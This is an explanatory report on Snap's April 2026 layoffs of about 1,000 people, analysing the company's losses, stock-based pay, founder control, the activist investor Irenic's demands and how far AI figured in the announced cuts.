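# Snap's April 2026 layoffs and the role of AI

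## Snap before the cuts: its business, its losses and its earlier layoffs

Snap Inc., based in Santa Monica, California, makes Snapchat, an app that people use mainly to send each other photos and short videos. Its two founders still lead it, Evan Spiegel as chief executive and Bobby Murphy as chief technology officer. On 15 April 2026 Snap announced that it would lay off about 1,000 people, and Spiegel linked the smaller workforce to advances in AI. Two weeks earlier, an investor had publicly asked Snap to cut 1,000 jobs. Snap had also never had a profitable year, and it had already made several rounds of layoffs without claiming that AI could do the work of the people it laid off.

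### What Snap sells

Snapchat is a free app that opens directly to the camera and deletes messages by default. Its "Lenses" use augmented reality (AR) to lay computer graphics over the camera's picture. In the last quarter of 2025, an average of 474 million people used Snapchat each day. Snap makes most of its money from advertisements, which appear as full-screen videos, sponsored Lenses, and sponsored messages among users' chats. According to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, advertising made up about 87% of revenue in 2025, down from 96% in 2023.

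Most of that shift comes from subscriptions. Snapchat+, which Snap launched in 2022, gives paying users extra and experimental features. More expensive plans add more Lenses or remove the ads. Snap had 24 million subscribers at the end of 2025, 71% more than a year earlier. Non-advertising revenue grew by $288 million in 2025, slightly more than advertising revenue ($282 million), despite starting the year about a tenth as large.

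Snap also makes AR glasses called Specs, which brought in little revenue in 2025. Only developers could get them, through a special programme, and Snap planned a consumer launch for 2026. In the meantime, Snap had to pay for the engineers, operating system and supply chain that the glasses needed.

### Why it lost money while growing

Snap's revenue rose from $4.61 billion in 2023 to $5.93 billion in 2025. Its costs exceeded its revenue in each of those years, but its spending per dollar of revenue fell from $1.30 in 2023 to $1.09 in 2025.

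Part of the problem is that Snapchat's new users live where advertisers pay far less to reach them. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 Snapchat gained 60 million daily users. The region that Snap calls "Rest of World" (everywhere outside North America and Europe) gained 64 million, while North America lost 6 million. In the last quarter of 2025 Snap earned $10.88 per daily user in North America and $1.24 in Rest of World. Rest of World had 60% of the users but brought in a fifth of the revenue, while 60% of the revenue came from North America, which had about a fifth of the users.

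Snap pays to serve every user, wherever they live. It rents nearly all its computing from Google and Amazon, and the bill grows with use. Infrastructure costs rose by $143 million in 2025, which Snap attributed to user growth and spending on machine learning and AI. The total cost of delivering the service, including payments to creators and publishers, equaled 45% of revenue.

In April 2021 Apple made it easier for iPhone users to refuse tracking across apps, which made it harder for Snap to target ads and to prove to advertisers that they worked. Snap still listed this as a drag on revenue in early 2026, along with competition from much larger companies such as Meta and Google, and disruption from changes to its own advertising system. In 2025 Snap showed about 17% more ads than the year before but earned about 10% less for each one, so its advertising revenue grew only modestly.

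Most of the remaining costs are for staff. Research and development alone cost $1.79 billion in 2025, or 30% of revenue, mainly to pay engineers, designers and other product staff. Snap has little control over ad prices in the short run but can decide how many people it employs, which helps explain why it has returned to layoffs whenever growth has disappointed.

### The 2025 results: a loss and a profit from the same accounts

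For 2025, Snap reported a net loss of $460 million and positive "adjusted EBITDA" of $689 million. Both figures are correct, so people arguing about Snap's finances could cite either.

Net income, or net loss when it is negative, is what remains after all costs under standard US accounting rules. EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization; the last two terms spread the cost of things like equipment and acquired technology over the years of their use. Snap's "adjusted" version also leaves out pay in shares, the payroll taxes on that pay, and certain irregular items such as the cost of layoffs. The steps from one figure to the other in 2025 were:

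| Step | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Net loss | −460.5 |
| Take out interest, other financial gains and losses, and income tax | −71.7 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | +163.6 |
| Add back stock-based compensation | +1,016.8 |
| Add back payroll and other taxes on stock-based compensation | +41.2 |
| Adjusted EBITDA (small difference due to rounding) | 689.5 |

Nearly all of the gap is stock-based compensation. Snap pays a large part of its employees' wages in its own shares, which staff receive in stages as they stay with the company. Issuing new shares uses little cash, but accounting rules treat their value as an expense. In 2025 this expense came to roughly $195,000 per full-time employee. Existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution, because each new share slightly reduces the fraction of the company that they own. At the end of 2025, employees and directors held awards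 covering a further 168 million shares, about a tenth of the shares then in existence.

The argument for using adjusted EBITDA is that it better reflects how the business is doing in cash. Snap's operations brought in $656 million of cash in 2025. The company ended the year with $2.9 billion in cash and securities and $3.5 billion of debt due between 2026 and 2034, so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money.

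But Snap's cash flow also makes the business look healthier than it was. In 2025 Snap spent $751 million buying back shares, more than the $437 million the business generated after paying for equipment and buildings. It said its latest buyback programmes aimed to offset part of the dilution from employee stock awards. So much of the "non-cash" stock pay ended up costing cash that adjusted EBITDA does not capture. Snap itself lists the exclusion of stock pay among the measure's limitations and calls that pay a significant recurring expense.

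The net loss was reduced by a $97 million gain that Snap made by buying back some of its debt for less than its value in the accounts. Without that gain, the loss would have been about $560 million. The operating loss, which excludes such financial items, is probably the fairest single number for the year. It was $532 million, down from $787 million in 2024 and $1.4 billion in 2023.

Layoffs affect net income and adjusted EBITDA differently. When an employee leaves and isn't replaced, the saving in salary improves both, but the saving in stock pay improves only net income. Severance reduces net income in the year of the cuts, but Snap excludes it from adjusted EBITDA as a restructuring charge. The saving in stock pay gives a company an extra reason to reduce its headcount if it wants positive net income as well as positive adjusted EBITDA.

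### Who controls the company

Investors who buy Snap's shares on the New York Stock Exchange can't vote to replace its directors over its losses, as shareholders normally can. Those shares, called Class A, carry no votes except where required by the law of Delaware, where Snap is incorporated. Class B and Class C shares carry the votes, and the two founders, Spiegel and Murphy, own all of Class C. At the end of 2025, Spiegel held 53.1% of the voting power and Murphy 46.4%, though together they owned only about a fifth of the company's shares across all three classes.

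Spiegel can therefore decide most shareholder votes alone, including those to elect or remove directors. The largest outside holder appears to be the Chinese technology company Tencent. Based on its latest disclosed holdings, from 2021, it would hold about 14% of all shares and less than 1% of the votes. Class A holders can't nominate directors or put proposals to the annual meeting, and they don't get the advisory vote on executive pay that most American companies must hold. Snap believes it was the first company to list only non-voting stock on a US exchange.

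Outside investors could not outvote Spiegel, but he had practical reasons to care what they thought. As directors and officers, the founders owe a legal duty to act in what they reasonably believe to be the shareholders' interest, and shareholders can sue. Investors can also argue in public or sell their shares. Selling has more effect at Snap than the voting structure suggests, because the company pays its staff in shares. If the price falls, Snap has to issue more shares to provide the same pay, which further dilutes existing shareholders, and employees whose awards have lost value are more likely to leave. Snap acknowledges that declines and swings in its share price have already required it to issue more stock to staff. Class A shares traded as high as $17.75 during 2024 and 2025, and closed 2025 at $8.07.

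### Hiring and layoffs, 2020 to 2025

Snap had about 3,000 full-time employees before the COVID-19 pandemic and roughly 6,400 by mid-2022. Digital advertising boomed early in the pandemic, and Snap "went on a hiring spree", according to Marketing Dive.

On 31 August 2022, Spiegel (2022) announced in a note to staff, *Restructuring and Refocusing our Business*, that Snap would cut its team by about 20%. He wrote that Snap had set its spending expecting revenue to keep growing fast, but growth in the quarter so far was 8%. Unless it cut costs, the company faced significant ongoing losses. Fortune (2022), citing Bloomberg, noted that Snap had not reported single-digit quarterly growth since its stock market listing in 2017. *Snap is cutting 20% of its workforce while slashing investments* (Barinka, 2022) similarly described the cuts as an attempt to rein in costs after advertising growth slowed.

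Snap also dropped whole projects, including its original shows, its in-app games, the Pixy camera drone and the social mapping app Zenly. Staff in the United States received at least four months' pay. Spiegel did not mention AI in the note. He wrote that the size of the cut should "substantially reduce the risk of ever having to do this again". He added that the team would still be larger than a year earlier, so headcount must have grown by more than a quarter in the twelve months before the 20% cut.

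The next round of layoffs was smaller, and this time AI was one of the stated reasons. On 27 September 2023, in *AR Enterprise Strategic Review*, Spiegel (2023) announced the closure of a unit that sold AR tools to retailers, such as virtual try-on for clothes. About 170 people lost their jobs. He gave three reasons: the product had turned out to need costly extra work to run on the web, Snap's weak results left it less money to invest, and generative AI had made it easier for companies of any size to build try-on features themselves. AI had made the product less competitive, but Spiegel did not suggest that it was doing the work of the people laid off.

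Snap made a larger cut in February 2024, laying off 10% of its staff, or about 530 employees, according to *Snap to cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its global workforce* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. (The report also lists a 3% cut in late 2023, which is very likely the AR closure, since 170 people were about 3% of the workforce.) Snap said the February 2024 cut was meant to reduce hierarchy and have people work together in person, so AI was again not the stated reason. Restructuring charges for 2024 came to $72 million, with more than half in research and development and most of the rest in sales and administration.

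By the end of 2025, Snap was back to about the size it had been before the 2024 cut. It had 4,800 full-time employees in September 2024, 4,911 at the end of that year and 5,261 at the end of 2025. That was a net gain of 461 people in fifteen months, not far short of the 530 it had let go. Snap reported in its 2025 accounts that it had added staff in both product development and sales, and 54% of all employees worked in engineering roles. The new jobs may have been needed, since revenue grew by 11% in 2025 and Snap had glasses to launch. But Irenic, the activist investor that pressed Snap for cuts in 2026, accused it of over-hiring.

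## September 2025 to March 2026: the turn to profit and the activist investor's demands

Snap's advertising revenue grew by only 4% year over year in the second quarter of 2025. On 8 September, Spiegel sent staff a long letter, *14 Years at Snap Inc*, about how the company should respond. He wrote that Snap was caught between giants with far more money and smaller rivals with lower costs and faster-growing ad sales, and called this a "crucible moment" (Spiegel, 2025). Less than seven months later, Irenic quoted the letter back to him, agreeing with its aims but complaining that Snap was pursuing them too slowly.

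### What Spiegel proposed

Spiegel wanted parts of Snap to work like start-ups. Five to seven "squads" of 10 to 15 people would each pursue one big new bet, with a single leader accountable for the outcome, a weekly demonstration and a new mission every 90 days. His model was Snapchat+, which began with a small team and had about 15 million subscribers within three years. The squads would have involved at most 105 people, about 2% of a staff that he put at 5,000. So this was an experiment within the existing organisation, and he did not present it as a way to run Snap with fewer people.

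In his letter, Spiegel wrote that AI already generated about a quarter of all code at Snap and automated more than half of the review tasks in Trust & Safety, the department that deals with harmful content. In customer support, the share of inquiries handled automatically had risen from 3% to 67%. He wanted to go further in these areas and in sales, where Snap was testing AI agents that could help advertisers. But he said the benefit to support staff was more time for "higher-value work", and he did not say anywhere in the letter that AI would let Snap employ fewer people. He also reported friction between teams that wanted to adopt AI tools quickly and the security staff, who worried that attackers could trick such tools into leaking passwords and other secrets.

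Most of the savings Spiegel proposed were in the cost of delivering Snapchat. Snap's gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, was 52%, and he saw a path to 60%. Snap would try to hold infrastructure spending flat from 2025 to 2026, change how it shared revenue with creators and publishers, and build its own payment system to avoid some of the fees it paid to other platforms. On 2025 revenue, eight extra points of gross margin would be worth about $470 million a year, slightly more than Snap's net loss that year. In principle, Snap could therefore have reached positive net income without laying anyone off, though Spiegel gave no date for reaching 60%.

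He also gave no date for positive net income, but said he wanted it because it would help offset the dilution from stock-based compensation and put "a stronger foundation" under the share price.

Snap was still hiring in the third quarter of 2025. Its headcount was 8% higher than a year earlier and its personnel costs were 12% higher, according to Snap's *Q3 2025 Investor Letter* (2025). The new staff worked on advertising, sales to smaller businesses, content recommendations and AR. Snap's hiring did not yet reflect any belief Spiegel had that AI would soon allow a much smaller workforce.

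### Accepting fewer users for more revenue

In his letter, Spiegel kept the goal of a billion monthly users, but by November Snap was prepared to lose some daily users if that improved its finances. It told investors that it was testing cheaper infrastructure in countries where it saw less long-term potential to make money, even though people there might use the app less.

Infrastructure cost Snap an average of $0.85 per daily user in the third quarter. In the fourth quarter, Snap's revenue per daily user in its Rest of World region was only $1.24. If users there cost about as much to serve as the average, infrastructure took at least two-thirds of the revenue from them, before any payments to creators or salaries.

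Snap was also trying to earn more from existing users by placing ads among their chats and charging them to store large numbers of old photos and videos. It expected both changes to put some people off. Snap warned that these changes, along with age checks and Australia's minimum-age law for social media, due to take effect in December, might reduce daily users in the fourth quarter. Daily users fell from 477 million to 474 million, a drop of less than 1%. With so many changes at once, it's hard to know how much of the drop resulted from Snap's own decisions.

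### The Perplexity deal and the Specs subsidiary

Snap also announced a deal in November 2025 with Perplexity, a start-up with a conversational AI search engine. Snapchat users would be able to use the search engine inside the app from early 2026. Perplexity would pay Snap $400 million in cash and equity over one year, as the service became available worldwide.

The money equaled almost 7% of Snap's 2025 revenue, and much of it would probably have been profit, since Snap did not have to find advertisers or subscribers to earn it. But the payments depended on the rollout, and the two companies reportedly could not agree on how to integrate the service. The deal ended in the first quarter of 2026, only weeks before Snap announced the layoffs. Snap lost a payment nearly as large as its 2025 net loss, which gave it a reason to look for savings regardless of what AI could do for its engineers.

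In January 2026 Snap moved its glasses, the other big financial question, into a new wholly owned company, Specs Inc. According to UploadVR's *Snap Spins Out AR Specs Into Its Own Subsidiary*, Snap wanted a distinct brand, a clearer valuation of the business and the option of selling a minority stake. Engadget's *Snap is spinning off its AR glasses into a separate business* cited a mid-2025 report by The Information that Snap was already considering a spin-off and looking for outside money to help it compete with Meta.

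A subsidiary makes it easier to bring in investors, but it doesn't reduce costs by itself. As long as Snap owns all of Specs Inc., it must include all of the subsidiary's losses in its accounts. Costs were still growing because Specs Inc. was recruiting for nearly 100 roles ahead of the consumer launch. Spiegel had written in September that the need for the glasses was "urgent", and he described them as the next kind of computer, but Irenic considered them a distraction.

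### Irenic's stake and its $26.37 target

Irenic Capital Management is a New York investment firm that manages about $2.5 billion. Adam Katz and Andy Dodge founded it in 2021. On 31 March 2026, the firm published a letter to Spiegel, *Irenic Sends Letter to Snap Inc. Co-Founder and CEO Evan Spiegel* (2026), and a presentation titled "Snap Back to Reality: Save Snap Now".

Irenic had an "economic interest" in about 2.5% of Snap's Class A shares, through ordinary shares and derivatives, which are contracts that gain or lose money with the share price without giving Irenic the shares. At the price Irenic used, $3.93, the position was worth less than $170 million. Irenic had no vote on Snap's directors, so it told Spiegel that "we can't tell you what to do" and that it could only try to persuade him.

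The fall in Snap's share price gave the activist investor an argument, because Snap paid its staff partly in shares. The price had dropped by about half, from $8.07 at the end of 2025 to $3.93. Awarding $1 billion of stock pay, roughly Snap's annual expense, would now take 254 million shares, or 15% of all its shares, up from about 124 million at the earlier price.

Irenic claimed that Snap's shares could be worth $26.37, and joked about the number's "false precision". A footnote to the letter gives part of the calculation. Irenic assumed that Snap would spend about $5.8 billion over three years buying back shares at $15 each, which would reduce the share count from 1,689 million to 1,302 million. With the company worth around $35 billion, each remaining share would be worth about $26.

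The nearly sevenfold rise would require the value of the whole company to grow about fivefold, the figure Herbst-Bayliss reported for Reuters, and the buyback to spread that value over 23% fewer shares. Both depend on Snap first becoming much more profitable. Spending $5.8 billion over three years means spending more than $1.9 billion a year, over four times the cash Snap generated in 2025 after paying for equipment and buildings. The target is best read as what Snap might be worth if nearly everything in Irenic's plan worked.

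### The demands

Irenic's proposals covered most of the business:

| Subject | What Irenic wanted | Its reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specs | Spin off the glasses business, or close it if it cannot fund itself | It has cost over $3.5 billion so far and uses about $500 million of cash a year |
| Workforce | Cut 1,000 jobs | Snap over-hired, and AI can replace many functions |
| Stock pay | Make two-thirds of awards depend on the share price reaching $10 and $15 | Stock pay is too high, and staff earn it simply by staying |
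| Advertising | Use AI to improve ad targeting | Meta and the advertising company AppLovin have made large gains this way |
| AI partners and data | Replace Microsoft and Perplexity with Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic; earn money from Snap's images and videos | Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, has many users, and rivals cannot easily copy the data |
| Buybacks | Buy back $5.8 billion of shares | The shares are cheap |
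| Voting | Give each Class A share one vote | The founders would keep control, and Snap could join stock indices that now exclude it |

TheWrap's *Snap Inc. Shares Jump Over 13% as Activist Investor Irenic Capital Management* reports the details of the workforce, AI-partner and buyback proposals from the presentation. Irenic still counted Perplexity as one of Snap's partners, although the deal ended that quarter.

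By Irenic's count, the voting proposal would give public shareholders 36% of the votes, so the founders could still outvote them.

The stock-pay proposal was harsher. The share price was $3.93 and would have to reach about two and a half times that to meet the first target and almost four times that to meet the second. Until then, most of each new award would be worth nothing to the employee, and some of the engineers Snap most needed would presumably have gone to companies with safer pay. Snap had also already begun to limit stock pay. Its February 2024 layoffs included several senior executives, and Woo's *Snap Targets Senior Leadership in Sweeping Layoffs* reports that Spiegel told staff one aim was to reduce stock pay for senior people. In the third quarter of 2025, stock pay and the related taxes were about the same as a year earlier despite the 8% rise in headcount.

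Irenic called Snap a potential "double AI winner" because it thought AI could both raise revenue and lower costs. In the opening slides of its presentation, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Snap Back To Reality*, Irenic argued that revenue could rise through better-targeted ads and faster product development, and that costs could fall because AI "can and should replace many existing functions". This went well beyond Spiegel's letter, which described AI as helping employees do better work.

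### The case for cutting 1,000 jobs

Irenic argued for the job cuts on the grounds that Snap had too many employees, having grown from about 3,000 before the pandemic to more than 5,200, and that AI could now do some of their work. The first argument would justify layoffs even without AI. In its letter, Irenic relied almost entirely on over-hiring and mentioned AI only through the example of another company, Block. Irenic made the AI argument directly in its slides, but the opening slides do not identify which jobs AI could replace.

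News Quantified, reposting CNBC's coverage, put the proposed cut at 21% of the workforce, but 1,000 people were 19% of Snap's 5,261 full-time employees. The 21% figure would require a base of about 4,760, and Irenic's letter does not give one. Irenic may have left out the roughly 500 people working on Specs, since it wanted Snap to part with that business. Or it may have used an old headcount (Snap had 4,800 full-time employees in September 2024) or rounded down from 1,100, which is 21% of 5,261. The first explanation seems the most natural, but it is a guess.

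The expected savings are even less clear. TheWrap reported that cutting 1,000 employees would lower cash personnel costs by "$30,000 per employee". If that means $30,000 for each person laid off, the total is $30 million a year, or about 1% of Snap's adjusted operating expenses, which is too low for a company with so many well-paid engineers. Irenic more likely meant $30,000 averaged over the whole workforce. With 5,261 employees, that comes to about $158 million a year, or $158,000 for each job cut, a plausible amount for salary and benefits. The cuts would also eventually reduce stock pay by about $195 million, based on Snap's 2025 average of about $195,000 per employee.

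On these numbers, Specs, Snap's glasses, accounted for a much larger saving than the job cuts. The $158 million saved from job cuts is less than 3% of Snap's 2025 revenue, while the $500 million that Irenic attributed to Specs is more than 8%. The Specs figure is Irenic's own estimate, and the two savings may overlap because some of the 1,000 jobs might have been in Specs. Even so, the job cuts alone could not have produced profits close to those on which the $26.37 target was based.

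### Had Snap failed to correct its over-hiring?

Snap had made three rounds of layoffs since 2022, so Irenic was wrong, taken literally, when it wrote, "Unlike your peers, you haven't course corrected." At the end of 2025, Snap's headcount was 14% to 18% below its 2022 peak, depending on whether that peak was about 6,100 employees, as The Next Web (2026) reported, or closer to 6,400, as in other counts.

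Irenic's complaint makes more sense if it is about what happened after the cuts. Within two years, Snap had replaced most of the people it laid off in 2024, and it was still much larger than before the pandemic. Irenic's starting point of 3,000 employees is also fair. Snap already had more than that at the end of 2017, according to Fortune (2018), so Irenic had not picked an unusually lean year.

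Headcount alone can't show that a company has too many people. Snap had about as many employees at the end of 2025 as just before the 2024 layoffs, but its annual revenue rose by 29% in those two years. To show that 1,000 of those employees were unnecessary, Irenic would have needed evidence about what they did, and its letter contains none.

### Do Meta and Block show that cuts raise margins?

Irenic pointed to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's "Year of Efficiency", a cost-cutting drive announced in November 2022, reduced its workforce by about 25% and raised its EBITDA margin by nearly 20 percentage points, according to Irenic. Layoffs raise margins if revenue holds up, because the company pays fewer salaries. But Irenic's letter also suggests another large cause of Meta's improvement, since it credited AI-based ad targeting with "dramatic improvements" in Facebook's revenue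 per daily user. Higher revenue also raises margins, so Irenic can't attribute the full 20 points to the smaller staff.

The comparison is even weaker given Snap's costs. Snap's adjusted EBITDA was about 12% of revenue in 2025, and $158 million of savings would have raised that to around 14%. Layoffs also would not change the fact that Snap rents its computing and earns very little from most of its users.

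Irenic wrote that Block, a payments company, had "recently announced" a 40% reduction in headcount by adopting AI, but gave no financial results, so the example provides no evidence about margins. At most, it showed that another technology company was willing to make a very large cut and give AI as the reason.

### Snap's reply and the market's

Snap's board chair, Michael Lynton, responded that the company welcomed shareholders' input and that the board and management were focused on "building a more efficient, profitable business" while investing with discipline, TheWrap reported. He pointed to steps Snap had already taken to improve cash flow and offset dilution, and said it would keep evaluating others. The statement did not mention layoffs, the glasses or voting rights, which left Snap free to accept or refuse any of Irenic's demands.

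Investors were more enthusiastic, and Snap's shares closed 14.4% higher that day, at $4.60, according to Bloomberg's *Snap Attracts Activist Investor Irenic in Call for Changes* (2026). That added roughly $1 billion to Snap's market value, several times what the company could expect to save in a year by cutting 1,000 jobs. The rise alone doesn't show which demands investors liked, or whether they simply expected an activist to make some kind of change more likely. Even then, the shares were down 43% since the start of the year.

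## 15 April 2026: what Snap announced

Two weeks after Irenic published its letter, Snap announced layoffs on almost exactly the scale Irenic had asked for. On the morning of Wednesday 15 April, Spiegel sent a note to staff, and Snap posted investor slides titled "Snap's Path to Net Income Profitability". Snap attached both to a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report important events.

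### The note, the filing and the slides

In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, Spiegel (2026) told staff that the changes would affect "approximately 1,000 team members", including 16% of full-time employees. Snap would also close more than 300 open roles. He referred again to the "crucible moment" of his September letter and wrote that the company had spent several months reviewing which work it most needed to do. He expected the changes to lower Snap's annualized costs by more than $500 million by the second half of 2026. He also wrote that advances in AI let Snap's teams "reduce repetitive work" and move faster, and he credited small squads using AI tools with progress on Snapchat+ and the advertising platform.

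In the main text of its *Form 8-K* (2026), Snap announced a plan to cut about 16% of its "global full-time employees" in order to streamline operations, move resources to its top priorities and reach positive net income sooner. Its description of the plan there did not mention AI, the 1,000 people or the $500 million.

Those figures appear only in the note and the slides, two attachments that Snap "furnished" rather than formally filed, which spares it one kind of liability for misleading statements in filings. Snap did formally file the description of the plan, which includes the 16% and the estimated cost of the layoffs, so it has more legal exposure for those two figures than for the others.

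The slides contain most of the financial detail, including new cost guidance for 2026 and an early estimate of first-quarter results. Snap also used them to publish some figures on its use of AI and to say that it wanted small teams and AI agents to share the most important tasks.

### How staff found out, and what they received

Spiegel asked everyone in North America to work from home that day. People in the United States who were losing their jobs would get an email within the hour, and those in other countries would hear more from their managers and HR.

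Departing US staff would receive four months of severance pay, healthcare coverage and equity vesting. Vesting gives employees ownership of shares they have been promised, so people who left would receive some stock they would otherwise have lost. The severance matched the minimum Snap gave US staff in 2022. For staff in other countries, Spiegel promised only to follow local processes and to "seek to provide comparable support".

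Snap warned that the layoffs could extend into the third quarter of 2026 or beyond in some countries outside the United States, where employers must consult staff or their representatives before eliminating jobs. The cuts in those countries were therefore formally only proposals. Snap did not name the countries or say how many jobs were at stake there.

### Which jobs and places

Snap did not publish a breakdown of the layoffs by country, department or type of job. A partial breakdown can be assembled from WARN notices, which the federal WARN Act requires US employers to send to state governments before a mass layoff.

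| Location | Jobs cut | Effective date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Santa Monica, California (headquarters) | 247 | 16 April |
| Palo Alto, California | 73 | 16 April |
| Bellevue, Seattle and Vancouver, Washington | 95 | 16 April to 16 June |
| Total | 415 | |

The California figures come from the state Employment Development Department's *WARN report for 7 1 25 to 6 30 26*. The Washington figure comes from GeekWire's *Snap cuts 95 jobs in Washington state as part of broader layoffs*. LayoffTracker's *Snap Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026), which collects WARN notices from across the country, lists only the same three filings.

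In California, Snap gave one day's notice of the layoffs. Most other employers on the state's list that month, including Sony Pictures and Disney, gave about two months. The law generally requires 60 days, but companies often pay people for the notice period instead. Snap's severance lasted about twice that long.

The 415 jobs are about half of the full-time jobs that Snap planned to cut. The rest were presumably abroad or at smaller US sites where Snap laid off too few people to have to file a notice.

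Only the Washington filing gives much detail about the jobs cut. GeekWire reported that most of the 95 people were software engineers and that the others included machine learning engineers, data scientists, product managers and recruiters. Cutting recruiters makes sense because Snap is also closing 300 open roles. The list also included a director of engineering for Snap's AI platform, so working on AI did not protect everyone from the layoffs.

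This does not show that Snap singled out engineers. More than half of its employees worked in engineering roles, so even a cut spread evenly across the company would have removed about 450 of them. The Washington offices may well have employed a larger share of engineers than Snap as a whole. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) instead named the product and partnerships teams as the hardest hit, but gave no source. Both accounts could be right, since Washington accounted for less than a tenth of the cuts.

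It's also unclear how much the layoffs affected Specs, the glasses business that Irenic wanted Snap to spin off or close. Spiegel did not mention it in his note. Two weeks earlier, Snap had bought assets from Rec Room, a Seattle social gaming company that was shutting down, and some of Rec Room's staff were due to join Specs. GeekWire could not establish whether any of them were among the 95.

### 1,000 people, but about 842 full-time employees

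Snap had 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025, and 16% of that is about 842, not 1,000.

Snap would have needed about 6,250 full-time employees in April for 1,000 employees to be 16% of them. That is nearly 1,000 more than it had in December, and there is no sign of hiring on that scale. Snap (2026) reported in its investor letter of 6 May that personnel costs in the first quarter were only 7% higher than a year earlier.

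The simplest explanation is that the 1,000 included people who were not full-time employees. Spiegel's wording suggests this, since he wrote of 1,000 team members "including" 16% of full-time employees. Snap's slides also support it, since they list "~16% of Full Time Team" and "~1,000 Total Personnel" on separate lines.

That leaves about 160 other people, though the true figure could be from about 80 to 240 because both of Snap's numbers are rounded. They may have been part-time employees, contractors or agency workers, but Snap did not define "team members" or describe who they were. None of the eight analysts who asked questions on Snap's 6 May earnings call asked about them (Snap, 2026).

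Many news reports merged the two numbers. TheWrap's *Snap to Lay Off 1,000 Employees* (2026) and an Associated Press story in Fortune both equated 16% of the global workforce with about 1,000 people. The abstract of Levine's Bloomberg story, *Snap to Cut 16% of Its Workforce in Quest for Profitability* (2026), refers to "approximately 1,000 full-time employees", which is almost certainly wrong. Sharecast News' *Snap to cut 1,000 jobs, shares spark* (2026) kept to Spiegel's wording.

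Los Angeles Business Journal's *Snap Founder Pivots to AI Amid Layoffs* (2026) made the opposite mistake, reporting that around 16% of the layoffs would affect full-time employees. That would be about 160 people, far fewer than the 415 in the state notices.

The Next Web added the 300 open roles to the 1,000 layoffs and called the total roughly a quarter of Snap's planned workforce. That share is too high because the total includes unfilled jobs and workers who aren't full-time employees, while the workforce figure counts only existing full-time employees. The 842 employees and 300 open roles are closer to a fifth of the planned workforce of about 5,561.

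Snap matched Irenic's demand for 1,000 job cuts if the total includes everyone affected, but fell about 160 short if it includes only full-time employees.

### What the $500 million refers to

Snap promised "$500M+" in annualized savings. It explained in a footnote to the slides that it had based this estimate on the second half of the year. It expected to save more than $250 million in those six months and doubled that figure to get a yearly rate, so the estimate was not a forecast of how much less it would spend in 2026.

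The effect on 2026 itself appears in the guidance, which is Snap's forecast of its own costs:

| 2026 guidance | Before 15 April | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | $1.6–1.65 billion | $1.6–1.65 billion | None |
| Other costs of delivering the service | 16–17% of revenue | 16–17% of revenue | None |
| Adjusted operating expenses | About $3.0 billion | About $2.75 billion | −$250 million |
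| Stock-based compensation | About $1.2 billion | About $1.05 billion | −$150 million |

The two reductions total $400 million. Adjusted operating expenses are Snap's running costs for research, sales and administration. They exclude stock-based pay, so the two reductions don't overlap.

Snap did not explain how the $400 million relates to the $500 million, but the timing accounts for most of the difference. The layoffs began in mid-April, with eight and a half months of the year left. Saving $400 million in that time works out to about $565 million a year, which fits "more than $500 million".

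The $500 million probably includes stock pay, although the guidance is too rounded to settle the question. Snap told investors in May that the restructuring would reduce stock pay, among other costs. If all of the $250 million reduction in adjusted operating expenses came in the second half of the year, doubling it would give exactly $500 million, which would suggest that the figure excludes stock pay. But in the same passage Snap said it expected part of the benefit in the second quarter, which would leave less than $250 million for the second half.

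On the more likely reading, nearly $190 million of the $500 million in savings would be stock pay. Saving it would help net income but not adjusted EBITDA, which excludes stock pay.

### Can layoffs alone explain it?

The saving per person looks very high at first, but it depends on how many positions the $500 million covers:

| Positions counted | Number | Saving per position |
| --- | --- | --- |
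| Full-time employees cut | 842 | $594,000 |
| Everyone affected | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| Everyone affected, plus open roles | 1,300 | $385,000 |

The last row is the most plausible. Irenic's figures seemed to imply a cash cost of about $158,000 per job, and Snap's stock pay averaged about $195,000 per full-time employee in 2025, for a total of roughly $353,000 a year. At that rate, 1,300 positions would cost about $460 million, not far below Snap's estimate. The calculation is rough because it treats everyone as an average employee, while contractors, for example, probably received little or no stock.

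The rest could have come from cuts to non-staff spending. Snap expected to pay to end some contracts and write down some assets, so it was evidently cutting more than jobs. It had also been reducing its marketing in countries where it earned little from users. Lower computing costs are a less likely source, because Snap left its infrastructure guidance unchanged.

Because Snap counted open roles, part of the saving was money it had planned to spend but was not yet spending. The same is true of the cut to its full-year guidance. In the first quarter, before the layoffs, Snap's adjusted operating expenses were $633 million. To reach the new guidance of $2.75 billion for the year, it would have to spend an average of about $706 million per remaining quarter, 12% more than in the first. Under the old guidance, the average would have been about $789 million.

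Even after laying off 16% of its full-time employees, Snap expected its running costs to rise during 2026. The consumer launch of Specs, due later in the year, probably explains some of the increase, though Snap did not break it down. Snap's reduced guidance for stock pay, $1.05 billion, was also slightly above the $1.02 billion it recorded for 2025. The layoffs did more to prevent a large increase in spending than to cut existing spending.

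Snap had a separate plan for the cost of delivering Snapchat. In the slides, it set a 2026 gross margin target of at least 60%, a goal Spiegel had described in September without a date. It gave no date for positive net income and promised only a "clear path" to it.

### What the layoffs would cost

Snap estimated a restructuring charge of $95 million to $130 million before tax, mainly for severance, contract terminations and assets that had lost value. It expected to pay $75 million to $100 million of this in cash and to record most of the charge in the second quarter.

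The charge comes to between $113,000 and $154,000 per full-time employee. Snap's restructuring charges in 2024 were $72 million, or about $136,000 for each of the roughly 530 people it laid off that year. The 2026 layoffs were larger than those of 2024, but by Snap's estimate the cost per person was similar.

The charge would offset about a quarter to a third of the $400 million reduction in the 2026 guidance, leaving Snap's pre-tax result $270 million to $305 million better than under its earlier plan. Adjusted EBITDA excludes severance, so it would benefit sooner than Snap's cash balance. In the United States, severance would offset about four months of the cash savings.

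### The share price

Snap's shares closed at $6.04 on 15 April, up 7.9% from $5.60 the day before, according to Stock Alarm's *Historical prices* (2026) and Stoculator's *Snap Inc. (SNAP) NYSE* (2026). The rise added about $740 million to Snap's market value, based on Irenic's count of 1,689 million shares.

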